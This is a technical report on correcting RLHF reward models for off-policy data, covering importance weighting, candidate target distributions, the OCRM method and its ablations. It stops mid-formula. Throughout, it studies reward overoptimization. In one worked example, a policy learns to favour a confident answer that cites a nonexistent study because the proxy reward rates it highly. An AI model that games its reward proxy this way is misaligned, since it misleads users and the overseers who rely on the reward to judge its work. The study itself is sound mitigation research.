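# Choosing the target distribution when correcting a reward model for off-policy data

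## The reward model, its training data and the candidate targets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. It uses a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The score stands in for a human judgement, because it would be impractical for people to read every response the language model writes during training. The reward model learns from comparisons that people made beforehand between pairs of responses from an early version of the language model. It then has to score responses from later versions, which write differently, and those scores can be badly wrong.

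One remedy, called importance weighting, is to keep the old comparisons but change how much each one counts. For example, if the later versions write long answers full of headings, engineers can refit the reward model with more weight on comparisons between such answers. To compute the weights, they must first choose the distribution of responses on which the reward model should be accurate, and there are at least five reasonable candidates.

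### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the three steps that RLHF usually has. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model to imitate example responses. The result is a policy, meaning the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Second, developers sample two responses to each prompt from this policy, ask people which they prefer, and train the reward model on the answers. This report calls the policy from the first step the data policy, μ, because it generated the responses that people compared. Third, a copy of μ generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the copy to produce higher-scoring responses. The current policy, π,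 is this copy at a given point in training.

What connects people's choices to numerical scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y has a gold reward r\*(y), the true strength of people's preference for it, which nobody observes directly. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r\*(y₁) − r\*(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

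Two responses with equal gold rewards split the votes evenly. A lead of 1 wins 73% of them and a lead of 3 wins 95%. The reward model's own score is the proxy reward, r, and training adjusts it to minimise the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

A comparison adds 0.31 to this loss if the winner's proxy reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that the predicted preferences and the best policy stay the same if every score is shifted by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A proxy reward of 2.4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, which matters when selecting "high-reward" responses.

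In the reinforcement learning step, developers rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. They maximise

(average of r(y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ μ).

The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses from π, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

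This problem has an exact solution, which several of the candidate targets use. Let π_r(y) = μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π_r(y)/μ(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. It multiplies the data policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's proxy reward, then rescales. The smaller β is, the more strongly differences in reward change the probabilities. The derivation does not assume that r is correct.

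### Overoptimization

Because r is never quite correct, the proxy reward can keep rising during training while the gold reward stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is hard to study because the gold reward is people's own judgment, which can't be observed directly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this problem with a design that most later work has copied. They treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. Using this "gold" model, they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They then trained much smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. When they optimised policies against the proxies, they could measure both the proxy and gold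 scores at every point.

They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and later fell. It followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose its form after looking at n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, so it predicted the results at larger n rather than only fitting them afterwards. Adding a KL penalty did little except make the gold reward stop rising sooner, much as stopping the training early would, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

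Gao and colleagues expected the main cause of the fall in gold reward to be the policy's move away from the reward model's training data, which makes their explanation relevant to reweighting. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where this helps. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy reward would not explain the fall, because selecting hard on the proxy would waste effort on the noise but still raise the gold reward. They did not isolate the effect of moving away from the training data in an experiment.

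As of October 2026, current models still have this problem, though it can be milder. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies from two model families, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold standard. By the end of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off but did not collapse. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty lost more gold reward after its peak. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a clearer decline in a medical test, where the proxy was a list of grading criteria and not a model fitted to comparisons. The gold score peaked at 31.2%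 around step 240 and then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Collecting more labels would increase the achievable gain in gold reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If the KL budget is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the gain by about 40%. They also proved an upper bound of this form that holds for any method of fitting the proxy to the labels, which would include any reweighting. The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent, so a label on one response gives no information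 about another. Real reward models do generalise between similar responses, and reweighting is meant to influence how they generalise.

### How importance weighting works

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on. Importance weighting instead changes the reward model, to make it more accurate on the responses the policy produces now or will produce later in training.

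The idea takes one line of algebra. Let q be the target distribution, the one on which the reward model should be accurate, and let ℓ(z) be the loss on a training example z. Developers want the average loss under q but hold only examples drawn from μ. Multiply and divide by μ(z):

Σ q(z)·ℓ(z) = Σ μ(z)·[q(z)/μ(z)]·ℓ(z).

The left side is the average loss under the target q. The right side is an average under the data policy μ, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight q(z)/μ(z). An example three times as likely under q as under μ counts three times. Reweighting requires μ(z) to be above zero wherever q(z) is. Language models satisfy this in theory, since they give every possible text some probability, however small.

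In RLHF a training example consists of a prompt x, two responses and a label. If the two responses come independently from μ, the probability of seeing the example is

P(x) · μ(y₁) · μ(y₂) · P(y₁ preferred to y₂).

Under the target the same example has probability P(x)·q(y₁)·q(y₂)·P(y₁ preferred to y₂). The last factor is the one that nobody knows, since it is the human preference that the whole exercise sets out to learn. But it is the same in both expressions, because a person who compares two given texts reacts to the texts and not to the model that wrote them. So it cancels, along with P(x), and the weight for a pair is

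w(y₁, y₂) = q(y₁)·q(y₂) / (μ(y₁)·μ(y₂)).

Ackermann and colleagues derive this ratio for the case where q is the current policy and periodically retrain the reward model with it. Computing the weight requires no new labels or samples, but it does require the probability that μ gave to each response in the dataset. Developers have these probabilities if they kept the data policy, but not if the comparisons came from an unknown source. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' ratios, so if each response is ten times as likely under the target as under μ, the pair gets a weight of 100. With unlimited data, the weights change the fitted reward model only if it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the gold reward exactly.

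### Five candidate targets

The formula for w leaves q open. The table lists the candidates, each up to the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one.

| Target | Formula | Reward that enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | q(y) = π(y) | none directly |
| Policy after further training | q(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(r(y)/β) | proxy |
| Best-of-n winners | q(y) = n·F(y)^(n−1)·μ(y), with F(y) the share of responses from μ that score lower than y | proxy, through ranks only |
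| High-reward tail | q(y) ∝ μ(y) if the reward of y exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0 | gold or proxy |
| Mix of comparisons | q(y₁, y₂), which need not split into q(y₁)·q(y₂) | depends on the rule for choosing pairs |

The formula for further training is the exact solution from above with π in place of μ. It gives the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it started from the current policy, with a KL penalty for moving away from that policy, and ran to completion. Here r has to be the proxy reward, since nothing better is available. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, note that the ideal weight for a policy of this exponential form depends on the true reward, which is unknown. They therefore study two substitutes, one using noisy observed rewards and the other using the scores of a frozen proxy.

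For best-of-n, we can rank all responses from μ by proxy reward and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's position is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). This density quickly concentrates near 1 as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at n = 64 about half of it (47%) lies above the 99th percentile. They also observe that best-of-n depends on the proxy reward only through the order of the responses. Doubling every score therefore leaves the winners unchanged but changes exp(r/β) a great deal.

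The formula with n·F^(n−1) suits continuous scores. When there are only a few possible responses, all with different scores, the exact probability that y is selected is F⁺(y)ⁿ − F(y)ⁿ, where F⁺(y) is the share of responses that score at or below y. This is the probability that all n draws score at or below y, minus the probability that they all score below it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the best-of-n distribution in this form, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) connects it to the density above.

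Scores from different prompts share no common zero, so a fixed cut-off of 2.4 could admit every response to one prompt and none to another. Setting the threshold by rank within each prompt, such as the top tenth of responses, avoids this. Responses can be ranked by gold reward or by proxy reward, and the two can select very different sets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, define their high-reward region by gold reward and analyse what happens when a proxy misorders the top few per cent. Gui and colleagues rank by proxy reward and average the gold reward over every position above a chosen cut-off.

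Every row of the table except the last defines a target distribution over single responses and forms pairs by drawing from it twice. The last row defines a target over pairs directly, for instance one that favours pairs of similar quality. The weight is then q(y₁, y₂)/(μ(y₁)·μ(y₂)), and the human preference still cancels as long as the rule for favouring a pair depends only on the prompt and the two responses, not on which response won.

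### One prompt, four responses

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale, and there are only four possible answers. Answer A is brief and vague. B is brief and correct. C is correct but padded. D is long and confident, and it cites a study that does not exist. People like B best, with C close behind, and dislike D most. The reward model has learned to score length and detail highly, so its proxy reward rises steadily from A to D.

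| Answer | Data policy μ | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Current policy π | After further training | Best of 64 | Tail by gold reward | Tail by proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.16 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.02 | 3 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.17 |

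The current policy here comes from one full round of KL-penalised training, with β set at about 1.44 so that each extra point of proxy reward doubles an answer's probability before normalisation. The four probabilities 0.72, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.02 become 0.72, 0.32, 0.40 and 0.16, and dividing by their sum gives the column for π. A second identical round gives the next column. Best-of-64 returns D unless none of the 64 draws is D, which has a probability of 0.98⁶⁴, or 27%. Both tails keep the answers with a reward of at least 2 and preserve their relative frequency under μ.

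A is still the most likely answer under the current policy, but C is the most likely after further training. D is the most common winner of best-of-64, though with n = 16 it would have been C. B is the most common answer in the tail by gold reward.

The same table shows overoptimization. From the data policy to the current policy to the further-trained policy, the average proxy reward rises from 0.42 to 1.00 to 1.81, while the average gold reward rises from 0.66 to 1.00 and then falls to 0.91. The reward model's accuracy also falls, although its scores have not changed. Among pairs of two different answers, the proxy reward favours the one people prefer 84% of the time on pairs from the data policy, 59% on pairs from the current policy, and 25% on pairs from the further-trained policy. In the remaining three columns it is practically never right, because it only gets comparisons involving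 A right, and A is almost absent from those columns.

Each comparison's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under μ. If the target is the current policy, a comparison of A with B has a weight of 0.78 and a comparison of C with D has a weight of 12.5. If the target is the winners of best-of-64, the weight for C and D is about 99, and the weight for A and B is close to zero. About four in a thousand comparisons drawn from μ would compare C with D.

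A target distribution over pairs can specify which answers are compared with each other, which a distribution over single answers cannot. For example, one dataset might have half its comparisons between A and B and half between C and D, while another has half between A and D and half between B and C. Each answer appears equally often in both, so the two datasets have the same distribution over single answers. But if the gold rewards always differ by 3 within pairs in the first dataset and by 1 in the second, people choose the better answer 95% of the time in the first and 73% in the second. Drawing both answers in each pair independently from one distribution can't produce either dataset, because any distribution that includes all four answers would also yield comparisons of A with C.

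## Correcting toward the current policy

The most direct choice is to set the target distribution q to the current policy π, which means making the reward model accurate on the responses the policy generates now. This suits reinforcement learning because each step makes the policy's own responses more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. The reward model's errors on responses the policy never generates therefore don't affect the step.

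### What the policy gradient needs

The direction of each step is the policy gradient:

average over y from π of (r(y) − V) · ∇log π(y).

Here V is the average proxy reward of responses from π, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that y becomes more likely fastest. The KL penalty adds another term, but computing that term doesn't require the reward model. Since ∇log π(y) averages to zero over responses from π, the gradient also equals

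½ · average over y₁ and y₂ from π of (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) · (∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)).

The reward model therefore matters only through the difference between its scores for two responses drawn independently from π. Bradley–Terry training fits these score differences, and setting q = π targets the fit to pairs drawn this way.

In the bread example, the current policy's average reward is 1.00 under both the proxy and the gold reward. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, the gradient for each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With the proxy reward, this gives −0.45 for A, 0 for B, +0.25 for C and +0.20 for D. With the gold reward, it gives −0.45, +0.40, +0.25 and −0.20. The gradients match for A and C, but training on the proxy would raise the parameter for D, the answer with the invented study, and leave the parameter for B, the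 best answer, unchanged.

Reweighting can fix part of this. Suppose the reward model can learn only one number, c, the points it adds for each step from A to D. The gold rewards rise and then fall, so no value of c reproduces them and the model is misspecified. With unlimited comparisons of answers from μ, the best fit is c = 0.75, because most of those comparisons set A against B or C, and the longer answer usually wins. If we weight the same comparisons to match π, the best fit drops to 0.20, because comparisons involving D count for more. Another round of training from π with c = 0.75 would lower the average gold reward from 1.00 to 0.99, while training with c = 0.20 would raise it to 1.03. If engineers refitted c continually as the policy changed, c would shrink to zero and training would stop at an average gold reward of 1.04, which is, to two decimals, the highest any policy on this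 path can reach.

Ackermann and colleagues make the argument for reward models in general. The parameters that fit best on μ usually differ from those that fit best on π. The two policies are the same only before the first update, so from then on standard RLHF estimates the wrong parameters. This estimate is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited comparisons from μ it approaches the parameters that fit μ, not those that fit π. The policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too.

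All of this depends on the reward model being misspecified. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model cannot fully represent human preferences, which is plausible but does not establish how large the resulting error is.

### The error bound

With a finite number of comparisons, weighting has a cost, and Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on it. Let L_π be the average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from π. Let r_w be the reward model fitted to N weighted comparisons, and r_best the model of the same class with the lowest possible L_π. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

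L_π(r_w) − L_π(r_best) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ)).

C is the largest loss a single comparison can add, and W is the largest weight a comparison can receive. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of this class can fit random labels on N examples. For the usual classes, it shrinks toward zero as N grows. Both terms on the right go to zero with more data, so the weighted reward model approaches the best one available for π.

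W multiplies the whole bound. In the second term, N weighted comparisons give the same guarantee as N/W² unweighted ones on μ. The largest weight on two different answers in the bread example is 12.5, for C against D, so 100,000 comparisons would count as 640. Weights are much larger for real responses, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes every token of a 100-token response 5% more likely than μ does, the response is about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000. The bound is too loose to be useful at weights like these, although it describes the worst case and typical errors can be far smaller.

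Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much worse the ordinary unweighted model does on π than the weighted one, and this bound stays above zero as N grows. That allows for a permanent gap but doesn't prove that one exists in any particular case. The bread example does have a permanent gap, since no amount of data from μ moves the unweighted fit from 0.75 to 0.20. Ackermann and colleagues add that even a consistent reward model doesn't guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

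### The algorithm

The policy changes with every update, so in principle the reward model needs refitting after every update as well. That would be far too expensive. Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, refits it once per stage instead:

1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons from μ. In the first stage the policy is still μ, so all weights are 1.
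2. Train the policy on k new responses with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Compute the importance weights for the new policy and refit the reward model to the same comparisons.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, reset the value function and the optimizer, and return to step 2.

After a correction, the reward model should be most accurate around the latest policy, so the KL penalty now measures distance from that policy instead of μ. The value function is a network that predicts the average reward V for each prompt. OCRM discards its predictions because they refer to the old reward model.

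In the language-model experiments, k is 100,000 and the number of stages, m, is two or three, which gives one or two corrections respectively. The extra time is small because generating responses takes up most of the total. For a model with 1 billion parameters, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO on the same number of responses.

### Results

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a two-dimensional problem. Each response is a point in a square, the gold reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and μ is a normal distribution around the centre. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to represent the bumps. It ranked pairs from μ well but became inaccurate as the policy moved, and under ordinary PPO the gold reward rose and then fell. When the reward model was refitted every 200,000 samples, using the raw weights that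 the theory prescribes, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The experiment shows that the method works when the model is badly misspecified and the weights stay manageable, as they can in two dimensions.

The language-model experiments used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave noise-free labels to about 278,000 pairs of responses and was later used to measure how often the trained policy beat a reference response. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The weights were raised to the power 0.001, which brings most of them close to 1 and moves the effective target most of the way back to μ.

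| Task and starting model | No correction | One correction (m = 2) | Two corrections (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

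The first row is the most reliable because it averages three seeds, each with its own μ and comparisons, and the standard deviations are between 1.7 and 2.9 points. The other rows come from single runs. The large gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a poor baseline. PPO reached only 47.3% there, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 64.8%. On the chatbot task the gains are only two to four points.

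A check with a different judge gave similar results. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, both labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% for PPO to 62.9% after one correction and 70.4% after two, again in a single run. In another single run, with the usual gold model, third and fourth corrections raised the win rate slightly, from 71.7% to 74.4% and then 74.9%.

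### How much of the gain comes from the correction

OCRM changes three things: the reward model, the reference for the KL penalty, and the state of the value function. Ackermann and colleagues separated the effects of these changes in single runs on the summarisation task with Pythia 1B. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons in this run. Resetting only the value function and optimizer raised the win rate to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original, uncorrected reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two.

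About two thirds of the total gain appears without any change to the reward model. The remaining gain is 1.1 points with one correction and 4.2 with two. Win rates on this task vary by two or three points between seeds, so the first figure could easily be chance, and the second is weak evidence at best that the correction helps.

Even those points may not all come from the weights. The ablation doesn't include a refit of the reward model with every weight equal to 1. Randomness in training alone would give such a model somewhat different mistakes from the first one, so a policy that had exploited the first model's mistakes for 100,000 samples could no longer exploit some of them. With weights as heavily flattened as these, an unweighted refit is the natural control. Without it, we can't separate the effect of correcting toward π from the effect of fitting a second model.

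Moving the reference also lets the policy end up further from μ. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested whether a smaller penalty β would work as well. Tuning β improved PPO, but even at its best setting PPO performed worse than OCRM, for which they had not tuned β. A moving reference seems better than a uniformly weak penalty.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same finding without any importance weighting. When Meta trained the image-reading part of its Llama 3 models with DPO, updating the reference as a moving average of the policy gave better human evaluations than freezing it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, also uses a moving average of earlier checkpoints as the reference.

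Ackermann and colleagues found that refitting the reward model less often worked better. Larger values of k, the interval between refits, gave a higher final gold reward and a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence from μ, and k = 10,000 did much worse than k = 100,000. The theory predicts the opposite, because a reward model that is right only for the policy it was fitted to should benefit from frequent refitting.

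They suggest that the value function is the cause. After each reset, it needs roughly 20,000 samples before its predictions are accurate, and until then the policy gradient is poor. With k = 10,000, the next reset comes before the value function has recovered. Their plots of its error support this explanation, but they did not test it by varying k with the value function left in place. They could also have varied k with GRPO, which they used for the 6.9B model and which needs no value function because it estimates V by averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

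If they are right, the result is weak evidence about how fresh the reward model needs to be, because a smaller k also means more resets and more frequent changes to the KL reference. But it does mean that OCRM as used in practice fits its own theory less closely than it first appears to, since after each correction the policy keeps moving away from the distribution the correction was for, for another 100,000 samples.

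### The same target without importance weights

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), by Zhou and colleagues, has a similar aim, but it multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by π(y₁)·π(y₂) without dividing by μ(y₁)·μ(y₂). Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if μ gives every response the same probability. In the bread example, the correct ratio gives the pair (C, D) 16 times the weight of the pair (A, B). WPO would instead give (A, B) 3.6 times the weight of (C, D), even though A and B already dominate the data. WPO beat plain DPO in three of the six settings in the table above.

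Two other methods use responses sampled from the current policy. These responses are easy to generate but unlabelled, so each method needs a substitute for labels.

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, generate synthetic preference labels. Their method, RLP, starts with a complete round of RLHF. The trained policy then generates ten responses to each prompt, and a second model groups them by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, RLP takes the highest-scoring response in that group as the winner and a random response from outside it as the loser. It refits the reward model on both the human and synthetic comparisons, then trains a new policy from the supervised fine-tuned model. A variant uses no synthetic labels and instead trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to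 the same prompt have in common and discard the rest.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the version with invented labels won 50.2% of simulated comparisons on a standard set of instructions, and PPO won 46.8%. With human judges, they won 57.4% and 55.1%. The variant scored between them in both evaluations. The gains are small, and the PPO figures come from an earlier paper with a slightly different set-up.

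The invented labels are also poor, agreeing with the simulated annotator only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The rule assumes that the most common answer is the best one, which is reasonable for a question with one correct answer, but people rarely prefer a response because it is typical. In the bread example, the vague answer A fills at least five of ten places about half the time, and RLP would then label it the winner over B, C or D.

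Lang and colleagues also labelled pairs from the policy using the old reward model's own ranking. These labels add no new information about preferences, and they agreed with the annotator only 56% of the time, so the reward model was poor at ranking the policy's own responses. Refitting the reward model on them still raised the win rate to 48.9%, an increase of more than half the full gain. As with OCRM, some of the benefit seems to come from fitting a reward model and training a policy a second time.

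Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of RLP and found it unreliable. On summaries with Pythia 1B it averaged 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three seeds. On the chatbot task it beat PPO with one model and lost to it with the other.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, leave the new responses unlabelled and try to make what the reward model learns from the old labels apply to them. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to tell the internal representations of labelled responses from those of unlabelled ones, while the rest of the network learns to make them indistinguishable. The reward output is trained on the human comparisons as usual at the same time. If the two sets of responses have similar representations, a rule that separates good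 responses from bad in the old set may also do so in the new one.

They prove a bound that has a different form from OCRM's:

error on new responses ≤ error on labelled responses + (K/2) · distance between the two distributions.

K limits how fast the reward can change between similar texts. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The penalty for a distant target is added rather than multiplied, and it stays finite even if the two policies never generate the same text. Unlike importance weighting, DIAL also works on comparisons of unknown origin.

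But the distance in the theorem is between the texts themselves, which training cannot change. Training shrinks the distance between their representations, and that helps only if good new responses end up near good old ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the network can shrink this distance by matching the wrong responses. In the bread example, it could place D, which is long and cites a source, next to C, which is long and correct. The two sets would then look alike, but the reward model would be confidently wrong about D.

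They tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on 227 harmful-sounding prompts, some of which a model should answer and some of which it should refuse. They adapted the reward model after each of 20 passes through the prompts. With a 2-billion-parameter policy and three seeds, the true reward rose faster than under ordinary PPO and was higher on held-out prompts. The true reward here depends only on whether the policy complied or refused, so a reward model has much less to learn than in open-ended writing. Their procedure adapts the reward model often without resetting the value function. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' explanation of why they had trouble with small k, but the tasks are too different for this to count as a test.

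### Fresh labels as the standard

The obvious solution, which all these methods try to avoid, is to ask people to label the current policy's responses. As early as 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* described a version of training in which labelling continues during reinforcement learning and developers periodically refit the reward model. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered labels on responses from the latest models, because the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

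Weighting can match the mix of comparisons that fresh labels would give, but it can't add information. In the bread example, about 4 of 1,000 comparisons from μ set C against D, and each has a weight of 12.5. About 50 of 1,000 fresh comparisons from π would set C against D. The total weight is the same in both cases, but with the weighted data it comes from only four people's answers. If one of them misreads the question, a quarter of the reward model's evidence on that pair is wrong.

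But in practice, fresh labelling has never aimed at π alone. For *Llama 2*, annotators compared responses from two different versions of the model, with varying degrees of randomness, to get more variety. Meta also kept older, public comparisons of other models' responses in the training mix. It saw no harm from them and suggested that they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, for the image-reading part of Llama 3, Meta in effect gave each batch a weight of 1 or 0, keeping recent batches and dropping those that were too far off-policy, for example because the underlying model had changed.

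Ackermann and colleagues did not compare OCRM with fresh labels, although their annotator was a reward model that could easily have labelled new pairs from π. That comparison would show how much of the benefit of fresh labels the weights recover.

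## Correcting toward the policy expected after further training

Engineers might set the target q to the policy that training is about to produce because they use the reward model to change the current policy π. Even if the reward model is accurate on π's current responses, the policy generates different ones after a few updates, and the reward model's errors on those begin to matter. This happens in OCRM between corrections.

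### A fit that is right at π and wrong one step later

Suppose responses differ only in tone, x, which runs from casual (negative) to formal (positive). People like a neutral tone best, and the gold reward is r\*(x) = −x²/2. The current policy is a little too casual. Its tones are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is a straight line, r(x) = c·x, so it cannot represent a peak. To keep the arithmetic short, we fit c to score differences by least squares. A Bradley–Terry fit would give different values of c with the same sign.

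For a policy with mean tone m, the best-fitting line has slope c = −m, the average slope of the gold reward over the policy's responses. At π this gives c = 1, which is correct in that slightly more formal responses would be better. KL-penalised training with slope c moves the mean by c/β and leaves the spread unchanged, so with β = 1/3 the mean moves by 3, from −1 to 2. The responses are now too formal, and the best-fitting slope for them is −2. The average gold reward has dropped from −1 to −2.5, even though training used the most accurate straight line on π.

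A reward model with c = 0.25 would have done much better. Training with it moves the mean to −0.25, where c = 0.25 is the best fit, and raises the average gold reward to −0.53. No other shift of the mean gives a higher gold reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

### What the target has to cover

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap in general terms by comparing the reward model's average error on the data distribution with the trained policy's regret, meaning the gold reward it loses relative to the best possible policy. The paper shows that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from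 a reference policy.

An average over the data gives little weight to errors on rare responses. In the bread example, answer D makes up 2% of the data, so overrating it by 4 points adds only 0.08 points to the average error. For a policy that always writes D, the average error is 4 points.

A short inequality shows which errors matter. Let π′ be the policy with the highest average proxy reward and π\* the one with the highest average gold reward. Since π′ scores at least as well as π\* on the proxy,

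gold(π\*) − gold(π′) ≤ [gold(π\*) − proxy(π\*)] + [proxy(π′) − gold(π′)].

A reward model can do harm by overrating responses that the policy then learns to write, or by underrating better ones that the policy then abandons. Correcting toward the forecast policy helps with overrating because it puts weight on the responses that training will favour. It helps less with underrating because q ∝ π·exp(r/β) gives little probability to responses with a low proxy reward. In the bread example, B is the best answer, but its probability falls from 0.20 under the current policy to 0.15 after further training. A target based only on the forecast would therefore put less weight than the current policy does on the comparisons that could reveal B's quality.

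### The forecast depends on the reward model

The formula for the future policy contains the proxy reward r, and refitting the reward model changes r. A forecast made with the old r can therefore be wrong for a policy trained with the new one. In the tone example, suppose engineers forecast the next policy using the old value, c = 1. They would correct toward a policy with a mean of 2, and refitting would give c = −2. Training from π with this new reward model would then move the mean to −7 and the average gold reward to −25, far worse than if they had corrected toward π.

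They could forecast again with the new value and repeat. With β = 1/3, repeating makes matters worse, as the next forecast after −7 is 20. With β = 2, the forecasts go from −0.5 to −0.75 to −0.625 and settle at −0.67, where the reward model and the policy it produces are consistent with each other.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models that change the data they have to predict. In one example, a bank charges a loan applicant more interest because its model predicts a default, and the higher interest makes the default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

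The stable and optimal models can differ, as their example of a biased coin shows. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θx. The prediction influences the coin, so that the true probability of heads is, for example, 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When x = 1, it predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads come up. The optimal model has θ = 0.33. When x = 1, it predicts an 83% chance, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable.

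Developers want a reward model to score responses correctly, and they gain nothing if it makes people's choices easier to predict. So the stable solution is the natural aim for a look-ahead target. Whether repeated retraining reaches it depends on how strongly the model affects the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

s · L / γ < 1,

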